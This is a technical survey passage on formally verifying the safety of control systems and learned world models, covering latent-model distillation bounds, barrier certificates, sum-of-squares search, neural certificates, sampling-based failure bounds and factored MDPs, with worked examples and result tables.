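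## The case for compression: verifying a learned low-dimensional model

A camera image of a pole balanced on a moving cart can have thousands of pixels, but four numbers describe the motion: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation speed. The case for compression is that many larger systems are similar. Their observations may have thousands of variables, but only a few may matter for safety. A developer could then train an encoder that keeps those few, learn how they change from step to step, and verify the resulting small model.

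### What an encoder has to preserve

A learned encoder φ maps a full state x to a latent state φ(x), and learned latent dynamics give the probability of each next latent state after an action. Taking the same action from x in the real system and encoding the result also gives a probability for each next latent state. If the two sets of probabilities always match, and no latent state covers both safe and unsafe states, the small model gives the exact probability of failure for any policy that uses only the latent state.

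The formal version of this ideal is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if they carry the same labels, such as "unsafe", and every action takes them into each class of bisimilar states with the same probability. If a camera films the two heated rooms, two images that differ only in curtain colour are bisimilar, so the encoder can give them the same latent state. Continuous states are rarely exactly bisimilar, so researchers use a bisimulation distance instead. This distance is zero for bisimilar states and bounds how much the probability of reaching a target or an unsafe region can differ between two states.

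This distance is usually too hard to compute for a continuous system. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) bounds it with a quantity that a developer can estimate from recorded runs. The paper's transition loss, L, is the distance between the two predictions, averaged over the states that the policy visits. For a finite latent model, the distance between two predictions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of latent states.

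This approach differs from an IMDP because L is an average. Suppose one latent state covers two room temperatures, and the warmer one occurs twice as often. The probability that the room leaves its comfort band on the next step is 0.1 from the warmer temperature and 0.4 from the cooler one. An IMDP would store the interval [0.1, 0.4], while a latent model that matches the average behaviour would store 0.2. That is off by 0.1 for the warmer temperature and by 0.2 for the cooler one, so L is about 0.13. The stored value is correct on average but only half the true risk at the cooler temperature.

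### Finite models distilled from a trained policy

Delgrange and colleagues start with a policy already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. They run it and use the recorded steps to train an encoder, a finite latent Markov decision process, and a simplified copy of the policy that uses only the latent state. Training such a copy is called distillation. The guarantees apply only to the copy, so a developer has to deploy it instead of the original.

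Each latent state is a string of bits. The encoder copies the environment's labels into some of these bits, so a safe state and an unsafe one never share a latent state. This works only if the environment supplies the labels. In the 2021 experiments, the strings had 9 to 16 bits, which allows between 512 and 65,536 latent states, few enough for a model checker. By comparison, DreamerV3's categorical variables alone take 160 bits.

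The transition loss limits how far the latent model's answers can be from the real ones. Let V be the discounted probability of failure, in which a failure t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, for a discount factor γ just below 1. Each step adds an error of at most L on average, and later errors count for less. The total is at most γL + γ²L + γ³L + …, which gives

average difference between the real V and the latent V ≤ γL / (1 − γ)

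This bound is attractive because the amount of data needed to estimate L does not depend on the number of variables. With Delgrange and colleagues' settings, about 33,000 steps are enough to estimate an upper limit on L to within 0.01, with 99.5% confidence. The factored models that Nazeri and colleagues learned from data needed billions of examples, because each cell required its own set.

The 2021 method used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data by reconstructing it. Without precautions, the network mapped every input to one or two latent states. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) avoided this with a training objective that includes the transition loss directly, and distillation became up to ten times as fast.

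The 2023 version also corrects a fault that resembles correlated noise in factored models. The earlier version predicted each bit of the next latent state independently. If a state leads to the goal half of the time and to an unsafe state the other half, independent bits assign a probability of one quarter to being both at the goal and unsafe. In the 2023 version, the prediction for each bit depends on the bits before it.

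The table shows their results for five standard control problems with γ = 0.99. Failure means reaching an unsafe position or angle in some problems and missing the goal in others. The last column is 99 times the limit on L, because γ/(1 − γ) = 99.

| Problem | State variables | Latent states | Estimated limit on L | V in the latent model | Limit on the average error in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
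| Pole on a cart | 4 | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| Car climbing a hill | 2 | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 38 |
| Two-link pendulum | 6 | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |
| Single pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53 |

A grid for the lunar lander with 8 cells per axis would have 16.8 million cells, about a thousand times as many as the latent model has states. The distilled policies also performed about as well as the originals in the real environments, so the latent states seem to keep most of the information needed for control.

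But this guarantee rules nothing out, because V always lies between 0 and 1 and the error limit is 13 or more. Limiting the error to 0.01 would require an L of about 0.0001. Part of the problem is that Delgrange and colleagues estimate L by comparing the predicted distribution with the single next state that occurred, which counts genuine randomness as error. For a latent model that correctly predicts a fair coin toss, L is 0 but the estimate is 0.5. A sharper estimate would help, but measuring a loss to within 0.0001 by the same formula would take more than 300 million steps.

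Averaging over visited states is another weakness, because a good policy rarely visits dangerous ones. If two states share a latent state, the bound on the difference between their values grows in inverse proportion to how often they occur. Averaging also explains why the latent model of the pole looks so much better than the factored model that Mathiesen and colleagues built for a similar system, since the factored model's bounds had to cover the worst point in each cell.

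### Intervals on a latent space

A latent model could store intervals instead of averages. The verifier would lay a grid over a continuous latent space and build an IMDP on it. With three latent variables and 20 cells per axis, the grid would have only 8,000 cells. Finding the ends of each interval is hard, because the bounds hold for the original system only if the interval covers every full state that the encoder maps into the latent cell. Those states form a set in the original, full-dimensional space, and if the encoder is a neural network, the set can have a very complicated shape.

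Restricting the encoder to convex functions solves part of the problem. To find which latent cells a box of full states can reach, the verifier needs the smallest and largest values of each latent variable over the box. Standard optimization finds the smallest value of a convex function efficiently. The largest value lies at a corner of the box, but a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, so finding it can again take time exponential in n unless the encoder has further structure.

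### Image generators in place of a camera

In some systems the physical state is already small, and the difficulty comes from the camera. Ordinary equations describe how the pole moves, but the controller receives only images, and nobody has a formula for the image the camera will take in a given state. In 2022 Sydney Katz and colleagues replaced the missing formula with a conditional generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images from the physical state and some random latent variables. The verifier can then analyse the generator, controller and equations of motion as one system with few inputs, even though the images inside it are large.

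Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* that the random variables make the results needlessly loose. These variables have no physical meaning, so it is unclear what range they should have, and the verifier has to allow for every image that any value in the chosen range could produce. Their proposed model has no random inputs and generates exactly one image from each state. For each task, they trained it on 10,000 pairs of states and 96 × 96-pixel greyscale images. The training objective penalizes differences between the generated and real images, and between the actions that the controller chooses for them.

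The verifier divides the region of starting states into between 3,600 and 6,400 cells. For each cell, it computes a set containing every image the model could generate, then every action the controller could take, and then every state that could follow. Linear inequalities describe these sets. The calculation is exact for the networks' linear layers and uses a slightly larger enclosing set for the other layers. After 20 steps, the verifier certifies the cell if every state in the final set meets the goal.

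This proves that the controller succeeds with generated images. To extend the result to real images (from a simulator, in these tests), Geng and colleagues ran the controller with each kind of image from the same random starting states and recorded how far apart the two runs drifted. They used these distances to calculate an error bound that should cover a new run with probability at least 0.95, then enlarged the final set by that amount. The last two columns of the table show the share of successful cells that the verifier could certify. A cell counts as successful if all 100 simulated runs from it succeeded.

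| Task | Error bound with random variables | Error bound without them | Cells certified before enlarging | Cells certified after enlarging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1.472 | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| Car climbing a hill | 0.054 | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Single pendulum | 0.358 | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

The losses depend on how large the error bound is compared with the goal. The pole has to stay within 12 degrees of vertical, or 0.209 radians. Subtracting the error bound of 0.093 leaves 0.116, so a cell that ends up well within the goal may still fail the test. With random variables, the error bound is 1.472, seven times the 0.209 limit, so no cell could pass. The car only has to get beyond position 0.5, and its error bound raises that threshold slightly, to 0.522.

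The 0.95 probability applies to a starting state drawn at random from the whole region, not to each cell separately. For the pole, the remaining 5% of starting states could in principle fill 180 of the 3,600 cells.

### Planning in latent space with calibrated errors

For many robot tasks, such as moving a rope that hangs between two robot arms, nobody has a short list of physical variables to start from. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) learn a compact latent state from images and plan safe movements in that latent space. Their encoder turns a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, into between 5 and 48 numbers. A single image does not show speed, so the latent state also includes the change since the previous image. The complete latent state has 10 numbers for a two-jointed arm, 24 for moving a cube or the rope, and 144 for pushing a T-shaped block.

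Even these are too large for a grid, so the method examines the area around one planned path at a time. It plans five or ten steps ahead and calculates how a prediction error at each step would affect later steps, given the controller's corrections. The possible deviations form a tube around the path. The planner chooses the path and the corrections together so that the whole tube stays out of the region a learned classifier marks as unsafe. It then takes one action, encodes the new image and plans again.

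For ten steps and 24 variables, 55 24-by-24 matrices describe how errors affect the state. They contain about 32,000 numbers in total, and this total grows only with the square of the number of variables. Planning took at most about 0.65 seconds per step on average, on one graphics card. The method avoids exponential growth in computation because it does not compute what would happen from every possible state.

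Nath and colleagues tested safety on three simulated tasks, each with 35 random combinations of start and goal. The arm had to avoid a range of joint angles, the gripper holding the cube had to stay below 9 centimetres, and the rope had to clear an obstacle. The table gives the share of runs that stayed safe.

| Task | Full method | Same planner without tubes | Learned safety filter | Planner with no safety constraint |
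|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube | 94% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 69% | 37% | 54% |

Allowing for prediction errors matters for the cube and the rope. The allowance interfered little with the task, since 31 of the 35 rope runs still reached the goal. But 35 runs are too few to show a very low failure rate, because even with no failures, the true rate could be as high as 8% at the 95% confidence level.

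The theorem behind the method is also much weaker than these results. It gives a minimum probability that the latent state stays in the tube, provided that prediction errors during use resemble those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues set the tolerated error rate to 10% for the arm and the cube and 40% for the rope. Even if that rate applies to a whole plan rather than to each step, the guarantee for the rope is only 60%. This guarantee covers ten steps, while the recorded rope movements average about 80 steps.

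The theorem does not cover two other sources of error. The method treats the latent dynamics as linear near the planned path and does not separately account for the resulting error. The classifier that marks unsafe states has its own error rate, which Nath and colleagues calibrated separately.

They did not run a safety test on the T-shaped block. It needed the largest latent state, and the planner reached the goal in only 52% of runs even without a safety constraint. They attribute the low success rate mainly to measuring progress by straight-line distance in the latent space, which is a poor guide when a task requires a complicated sequence of movements.

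### A proposal for verifiable foundation world models

Each of these models covers one task in a fixed environment, and its error estimates may stop being valid when the environment or the policy changes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes persistent world models that agents could reuse for many tasks and that would include an up-to-date measure of their own reliability. It is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

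Its main example is a delivery robot in a warehouse. After training mostly in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut that its world model predicts to be safe, although forklifts sometimes use it. The verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified because the robot has hardly any data from there. To do this, the verifier would need error estimates for particular parts of the environment, instead of a single average over the states the policy visits. Verification would continue throughout learning, so the verifier could also reject a policy change that reduced the safety margin too far.

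If the robot met something new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would write a small world model as a program in the input language of a model checker like PRISM. The model checker would look for errors and counterexamples, the language model would revise the program, and the robot would act on the result and gather more data. The program has explicit states and transitions that existing tools can analyse, but a model checker cannot check whether it describes the warehouse correctly.

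Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be too slow, and that errors could build up across revisions. The proposal also needs much tighter error estimates than the current ones, which Delgrange describes as conservative and often static. For the lunar lander, the error bound would have to fall from 13 to well below 1 before it could certify anything.

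## The case for leaving the grid: certificates and sampling

The methods described so far replace a system with a finite or smaller model and compute probabilities on that model. Two other approaches, certificates and sampling, work on the original system. A certificate is a single function that proves a bound on the probability of failure. Sampling means running the system many times and counting the failures.

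### How one function can bound the risk

Lavaei and colleagues give the exponential cost of grids as the reason why researchers developed barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state a number, low where the system starts and high where it is unsafe. For two numbers η and c, neither of them negative, it has to satisfy four conditions:

B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x

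B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x

B(x) ≤ η for every starting state x

average of B(x') ≤ B(x) + c for every safe state x

The probability of entering the unsafe region within H steps is then at most η + cH.

The proof comes from the theory of betting. Let W be B(x) plus c times the number of steps remaining. In each step, B rises by at most c on average and the second term falls by exactly c, so W never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. Another example is the money of a gambler who never has an advantage and never goes into debt. If the gambler starts with 5 cents, the chance of ever reaching a dollar is at most 5%, because a higher chance would make the average outcome more than 5 cents.

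W starts at η + cH or less. Suppose a run stops as soon as the system becomes unsafe. W is at least 1 at that moment and is never negative, so the average of W at the end of the run is at least the probability of failure. This average cannot exceed the starting value, so the probability of failure is at most η + cH.

Mathiesen also proves the bound by induction on the number of steps remaining. With k steps to go, B(x) + ck is at least the true probability of failure from x. A barrier certificate therefore replaces the κⁿ entries in robust value iteration's table of values with one formula.

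A single heated room shows how this works. Let y be the difference between the room's temperature and 20 °C. At each step a controller halves the difference, and Gaussian noise v with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees disturbs it:

y' = 0.5y + v

The room starts within 0.1 degrees of 20 °C and is unsafe when it is at least a degree away. The function B(y) = y² is at least 1 in the unsafe region and at most 0.01 at the start. The average of (0.5y + v)² is 0.25y² + 0.04, which exceeds y² by 0.04 − 0.75y². That difference is at most 0.04, so c = 0.04. Over ten steps, the probability of failure is at most 0.01 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.41.

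The true probability is about 0.0001. The bound is so loose because c has to cover the largest rise in B from any safe state. That rise occurs at exactly 20 °C, where any noise moves the room away from its target. The formula adds c for every step, so the bound exceeds 1 after 25 steps. Higher powers of y give tighter bounds because they stay closer to zero in the middle of the band.

| B(y) | η | c | Bound on failure over ten steps |
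|---|---|---|---|
| y² | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| y⁴ | 0.0001 | 0.0058 | 0.058 |
| y⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.0022 | 0.022 |

If c is zero, the bound is η for any number of steps, but few systems have a function B that never rises on average. Samari and colleagues describe a variant that lets B rise by a limited amount in a single step, provided that it does not rise on average over any k steps in a row.

### Searching for a polynomial

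With many variables, a computer has to find B. The standard method makes B a polynomial of fixed degree and treats its coefficients as unknowns. If the system's equations are also polynomials, each of the four conditions requires some polynomial never to be negative on some region. Testing this directly is hard, so the computer tries to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y².

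A polynomial of degree 2d is a sum of squares exactly when it equals mᵀQm, where m lists every product of the variables up to degree d and Q is a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning zᵀQz ≥ 0 for every z. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization, can search for Q. *Optimization over Nonnegative and Convex Polynomials With and Without Semidefinite Programming* (2018) explains that this search takes polynomial time at a fixed degree. With n variables, the polynomial has (n + 2d)! / (n! (2d)!) coefficients, and Q has (n + d)! / (n! d!) rows.

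| Variables | Coefficients, degree 4 | Rows of Q, degree 4 | Coefficients, degree 12 | Rows of Q, degree 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 330 | 36 | 50,388 | 1,716 |
| 50 | 316,251 | 1,326 | 2.2 trillion | 32 million |
| 1,000 | 42 billion | 501,501 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |

A degree-4 polynomial in 50 variables has 316,251 coefficients, far fewer than the roughly 10¹⁵ cells in a grid with only two cells per axis. Going from 50 to 100 variables multiplies the number of coefficients by about 15 and the number of cells by about 10¹⁵.

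Polynomial growth can still be too fast for a computer. According to *A practical, fast method for solving sum-of-squares problems for very large polynomials* (2024), existing solvers ran out of memory or became very slow on a general degree-4 polynomial in 40 variables. Restricting the form of Q turns the search into a linear or second-order cone program. *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (2019) reports that these programs are much faster to solve but may not give the best solution. Engineers used this approach to design controllers that stabilized a model of a humanoid robot with 30 state variables and 14 inputs. *Response to "Counterexample to global convergence of DSOS and SDSOS hierarchies"* (2017) describes this problem as well beyond ordinary sum-of-squares methods. Stabilizing the robot is a different task from bounding its probability of failure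 under noise.

The degree is often a greater obstacle than the number of variables. To check the fourth condition, the verifier must substitute the system's equations into B, so a degree-4 barrier and degree-3 equations produce a degree-12 polynomial. But low-degree barriers can give very loose bounds. Mathiesen compared polynomials with a neural network on three small systems, and the table gives the certified probability of staying safe.

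| Barrier | Linear system, 2 variables | Polynomial system, 2 variables | Car, 3 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree 4 | 0.691 | 0 | None found |
| Polynomial, degree 8 | 0.975 | 0.233 | None found |
| Polynomial, degree 13 | 0.998 | 0.681 | None found |
| Neural network | 0.99997 | 0.992 | 0.870 |

Mathiesen concludes that a good bound typically required a polynomial of degree 12 or higher. Even a very high degree may not be enough if the unsafe region has an awkward shape. In another two-variable test, with two small obstacles near the starting region, a polynomial of degree 30 certified a probability of only 0.075, while other kinds of barrier certified about 0.93. A good bound requires B to reach 1 at each obstacle but be close to zero a short distance away, which polynomials do badly.

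### PRoTECT's results in 2025

PRoTECT, the tool that searched for barrier certificates in the 2025 competition, uses the sum-of-squares method. Abate and colleagues report these results for its discrete-time benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Variables | Degree of B | Certified probability of safety | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, one room | 1 | 2 | 0.999 | 0.1 seconds |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 6 | 0.80 | 15 seconds |
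| Automated anaesthesia | 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 2 seconds |
| Integrator chain | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 32 seconds |
| Building, larger version | 4 | 2 | 0.999 | 2 seconds |

PRoTECT's times are short and its probabilities much higher than those from grids, but the results are not directly comparable because the tools solved different problems. IntervalMDP.jl, which uses a grid, gave average lower bounds of 0.34 for the anaesthesia benchmark and 0.06 for the four-variable building. PRoTECT set the control inputs to zero for both benchmarks and used a different safe region for the building, and its guarantee covers only a chosen set of starting states.

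Two of the results also have problems as printed. In the larger building, the starting region lies outside the region that the analysis covers. In the integrator chain, each variable can start anywhere between −10 and 10 and has to stay below 10.1. At each step the first variable grows by a tenth of the second, so if they start at 10 and 5, the first moves to about 10.5. The system will probably become unsafe immediately, so a guarantee of 0.75 for every starting state cannot be true. The cause may be a misprint in the equations or regions, or a numerical solution that does not quite satisfy the conditions.

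Numerical errors are a known weakness of this approach. Certificates from numerical optimization generally cannot guarantee safety until a separate step verifies them (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026, *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*).

### Why neural certificates bring cells back

A neural network can represent more complicated functions than a polynomial of manageable degree. Training adjusts the network until it satisfies a certificate's conditions at many sampled states. Those conditions must hold at every state, so a verifier then has to check the regions between the samples.

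Mathiesen does this by dividing the state space into boxes. For each box, a program called CROWN computes two linear functions, one that stays below the network's output throughout the box and one that stays above it. For the fourth condition, the verifier also divides the range of the noise and weights the result for each part by its probability. If the linear functions satisfy the conditions, so does the network. If they are too far apart to show whether it does, the verifier splits the box and tries again.

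With a uniform grid of 320 × 320 boxes, the certified probability was zero for both two-variable systems. Splitting boxes where needed raised it above 0.99 for both. Mathiesen warns that the number of boxes still grows combinatorially with the number of variables, and calls this the curse of partitioning.

Since the boxes are needed anyway, Mathiesen and co-authors also tried a barrier without a neural network, with one constant value per cell. Linear programming or gradient descent can find these values, using the same kind of transition bounds as an IMDP. For a linearized quadcopter model with eight variables, 128,000 cells gave a certified probability of 0.56 over ten steps, after about 11 hours of computation. For the same system, a polynomial barrier of degree 2 certified nothing, and the computation for degree 4 ran out of memory. The quadcopter model has one more variable than the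 best grid result, but the method still depends on cells, about four per axis.

Certificates for systems without noise have scaled slightly further. For these systems, B must be positive at every unsafe state, zero or negative at every starting state, and decreasing wherever it equals zero, so that no path from a starting state can reach an unsafe one. Kranzlmüller and colleagues built the check into training by using a loss that covers whole sets of states instead of single points, so a loss of zero proves that B meets all three conditions. The method succeeded on all 13 test systems, the largest of which had nine variables and took 1.1 seconds.

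Only the surface where B equals zero needs a detailed check, and the method finds it by repeatedly splitting the state space and discarding the pieces that cannot contain it. For a given number of pieces, the time per training step grows polynomially with the number of variables. The number of pieces depends on the shape of the surface, and in high dimensions it could become very large. In the tests, the form of the equations affected the running time more than the dimension did. A two-variable system with exponential terms took 19 seconds, much longer than the nine-variable system.

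The largest neural certificates seem to handle fewer variables when the system has noise. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a method for stochastic differential equations, which model noise in continuous time. Its certificates satisfy the conditions over the whole state region, but the method is still limited to five variables.

### Could AI find the proofs?

Finding a proof can be very hard even when checking it is easy. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that this makes proofs a good way to control powerful AI. An untrusted AI system could search for the proof, and people would need to trust only the small program that checks it. Dalrymple relies on a similar argument when he expects powerful AI to help search for proofs about world models.

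AI systems can already write proofs that a computer can check, including proofs about software. Such a proof can show that no input up to a set size will make a program crash with a memory error. Writing these proofs by hand can be very slow. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took about 20 person-years.

Success with software is only partial evidence that AI could do the same for world models, because software is easier to verify. Programmers write code in small functions that depend on simple facts, such as an index being smaller than the length of a list. A proof can follow the same structure, so its length need not grow much faster than the program. The weights of a learned world model are not designed to have this structure, and the statement to prove is a bound on a probability that may depend on every variable at once.

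Some models very likely have no short proof. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk showed that checking a compactly written policy over a long run is PSPACE-complete. If every true bound had a proof that a computer could check in polynomial time, all PSPACE problems would belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, which very few complexity theorists believe. A more capable AI would not help, because the proof would be too long to write down. This is again a worst-case result, and a world model that people want to verify may have a short proof, as the 50-variable integrator chain does.

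A short certificate can still take a lot of computation to check. A sum-of-squares certificate is quick to check because it includes the matrix Q. A laptop can test whether a 1,326 × 1,326 matrix is positive semidefinite in about a second, although a strict proof also has to account for rounding. A neural barrier may have only a few thousand weights, but the verifier has to split the state space to check it, and that takes most of the computation. An AI system that proposed a neural barrier for a thousand variables would still have most of the work left, because it would also have to supply an argument for why the conditions hold everywhere.

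A failed search proves nothing here either, because, as Samari and colleagues note, barrier certificates are generally sufficient for safety but not necessary.

### Counting failures in simulated runs

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) argues that proofs covering every situation are impractical for systems such as self-driving cars and household robots. It proposes proving instead that the average failure rate, over the situations the system will meet, is below a fixed threshold. A developer can do this by sampling.

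Suppose that a policy fails with probability p in each run. The probability that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is never more than e^(−pN). If p is 3/N or more, this is at most e⁻³, or just under 0.05. After N runs without a failure, a developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that

p < 3/N

This argument doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so a system with a million variables needs the same number of runs as a system with two, although each run may take longer. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only increases the bound from 3/N to 6.9/N. A single failure among the N runs raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/N.

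Sampling takes many runs because acceptable failure rates can be extremely low. He and colleagues mention a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which half the respondents in one survey would accept from self-driving cars, and a standard of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft. By the 3/N rule, verifying the car rate takes 6 million runs without a failure, and verifying the aircraft rate takes 3 billion. If each run takes a millisecond, one processor needs 100 minutes for the car rate and 35 days for the aircraft rate. If each run takes a second, as it might with a large learned world model, the aircraft rate takes 95 years on one processor, or 35 days on a thousand. That is a lot of computation, but it is possible, unlike checking a grid with 10³⁰¹ cells.

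He and colleagues call this the curse of rarity. Nearly all the runs are uneventful and reveal very little about how the system fails.

### Estimating rare collisions

Abate and colleagues describe a lane-change benchmark with ten continuous variables, five for each of two self-driving cars. That is more than any grid in the competition could handle. The cars start in the left and right lanes and decide at the same time to move into a gap in the middle lane. One of them can detect the other when their awareness zones, ellipses drawn around the cars, overlap. After a random delay, it estimates the time to a collision and returns to its lane if that time is too short.

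The table compares plain simulation with a splitting method. It gives the size of the awareness zone as a multiple of a smaller ellipse that just encloses the car.

| Size of awareness zone | Collision probability, splitting | Collision probability, plain simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6275 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |

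Splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For the cars, each stage could be a shorter distance between the two. The method simulates many runs and keeps those that reach the first distance. It then copies these runs, continues each copy with fresh noise, and keeps those that reach the second distance. This repeats until some runs end in a collision. Multiplying the fractions that survive each stage gives an estimate of the collision probability. If 9% of the runs survive each of six stages, the estimate is 0.09⁶, or about 5.3 × 10⁻⁷. With a thousand runs per stage, this takes 6,000 partial runs, while plain simulation would need about 1.9 million runs, on average, to produce one collision.

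The two methods agree fairly well where collisions are common enough for both to observe them. The largest zone has no such check, and its published figure is an estimate without a confidence interval. Splitting can also give a poor estimate if the stages are badly chosen. If some collisions happen suddenly, between cars that were far apart a moment earlier, few of the copied runs will lead to them and the estimate will usually be too low. The 3/N bound takes much more computation, but it holds however the failures occur.

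### Calibrating a prediction error

Sampling can also put a limit on a quantity, such as the error of a learned model. The usual method is conformal calibration. A developer records 99 runs, measures the largest prediction error in each, and uses the 95th smallest of these errors as the limit. If a new run comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the limit only if it is among the five largest, so the limit holds with probability at least 0.95.

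This method requires no assumption about the shape of the errors or the model's inner workings. The number of variables does not matter either, because each run contributes a single number. Geng and colleagues used it to obtain their error bounds for generated camera images. Designers of latent safety filters, which block actions that a compressed model predicts to be unsafe, can use it to set their thresholds.

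However, the 0.95 is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the developer might have recorded. With any one set, the true figure could easily be 0.92 or 0.98. Conformal calibration also needs many runs to certify a low failure rate. With N recorded runs, the smallest rate it can certify is 1/(N + 1), so a rate of 10⁻⁹ takes about a billion runs.

### What a sample does not cover

A bound from sampling applies to one policy, which the developer has to fix before the test. If a developer tests 1,000 policies and picks one that never failed, being 95% confident in that choice requires allowing for the possibility that any of the 1,000 was lucky, which raises the bound from 3/N to 9.9/N. The increase is modest because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. But if a developer retrains a policy after every failure and tests it on the same runs, the bound no longer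 applies, and the new policy needs new runs.

The bound also depends on the distribution of the samples. Three million crash-free runs on dry roads show that crashes there are rare, but the result doesn't extend to icy roads. Even within the sampled distribution, the average failure rate can be low when failure is certain from some state, if the system seldom starts there. He and colleagues explicitly accept this by defining safety to allow failures in some unusual situations as long as the overall rate is low. That may be reasonable for ordinary traffic, but it is less reassuring if an opponent can steer the system towards its weak points. A barrier certificate avoids this problem because its bound holds for every state in the starting region.

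Some methods combine the two approaches by checking the conditions of a barrier certificate at sampled states. If a fixed function satisfies them at 3,000 random states, the 3/N rule shows with 95% confidence that it violates them in less than 0.1% of the state space. But a run may pass through that 0.1% at every step, so this alone does not bound the probability of failure.

A verifier can cover the states between the samples by using a limit on how fast the function and the system can change, which is one of the kinds of guarantee in the survey by Samari and colleagues. The samples then have to be close enough together for the limit to cover every state between them. With ten sample points along each axis, this takes 10 billion samples for ten variables and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for a thousand.

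## Do the parts of a realistic environment stay separable?

Factoring and composition work best when a verifier can treat the environment part by part. This has three requirements, and a system can meet some without the others. The noise must be independent, meaning that the chance events acting on different variables in one step are unrelated. Dependence must be sparse, meaning that each variable's next value depends on only a few current values. Values must be simple, meaning that the probability of success can be built from functions of a few variables each, however many steps remain. Independent noise is enough to save memory, but avoiding exponential growth in computing time also requires simple values, which are the hardest of the three to obtain.

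### How local influence spreads

In a model of 20 rooms along a corridor, the noise in each room is independent. Each room's next temperature depends on its own current temperature and those of its immediate neighbours, so the dependence is sparse. We want the probability that room 10 will be in its comfort band t steps from now. Room 10's temperature depends on three rooms after one step, five after two steps, and up to 2t + 1 after t steps.

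| Steps ahead | Rooms that matter | Entries in the table of values, 8 cells per room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 512 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.1 million |
| 5 | 11 | 8.6 billion |
| 10 | 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

After three steps, the calculation involves seven variables, which is about the limit for general-purpose grid methods. On a square floor plan where each room has four neighbours, it involves 25 rooms after three steps.

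Requiring every room to stay comfortable causes a different problem. With one step left, the probability of success is a product of 20 factors, one for each room, and each factor depends on three temperatures. With two steps left, the verifier has to average this product over the possible next temperatures. Neighbouring factors share variables, so the verifier generally can't average each factor separately and multiply the results. The tensor method avoids this problem only because its robots don't affect one another's motion.

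Koller and Parr described the same problem for Markov decision processes in general in *Computing Factored Value Functions for Policies in Structured MDPs* (1999). They explained in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2000) that the value function generally comes to depend on every variable that directly or indirectly influences the reward. In a factory, for example, the quality of a part depends directly only on the production cell that makes it and the cells that supply it. But as Guestrin, Koller and colleagues note in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2003), a fault early in the line can eventually affect the whole factory.

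### When distant influence is weak

A variable can depend on all the others and still be almost unaffected by most of them. Suppose each room keeps 0.6 of its deviation from the target temperature at each step and picks up 0.1 of each neighbour's. If a room ten doors away starts one degree warmer, the effect on room 10, added up over all later steps, is less than 0.00001 degrees.

A verifier could then study only the seven rooms centred on room 10 and let the rooms just outside them take any temperature within a degree of the target. At worst, those outside rooms would shift room 10 by about 0.01 degrees. This bound holds if a separate proof shows that the outside rooms stay within a degree of the target. Assume-guarantee reasoning handles this kind of assumption.

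The argument depends on the coefficients. If each room keeps 0.5 of its deviation and picks up 0.25 of each neighbour's, the deviations spread without shrinking in total. In a long corridor, a one-degree change ten doors away still shifts a room by 0.011 degrees after 50 steps, so a patch of seven rooms is no longer enough. Small-gain conditions test whether the coupling is weak enough for deviations to shrink.

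In response to their own negative result, Koller and Parr argued that many value functions can be closely approximated by a weighted sum of functions that each depend on only a few variables. Guestrin and colleagues developed this idea into algorithms that handled problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. In one of their examples, a failed machine in a computer network makes its neighbours more likely to fail, and the approximate value function could have one term for each machine.

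How close an approximation is depends on how one measures the error. Koller and Parr give an example with four states in a row, where only the middle two earn a reward. Under a policy of always moving right, the system spends 89% of its time in the last state and 0.1% in the first. An approximation weighted by these frequencies fits the last states well but wrongly ranks the first state above the second. The algorithm then alternates between always moving left and always moving right, both of which are poor policies. With equal weights, it finds the best policy.

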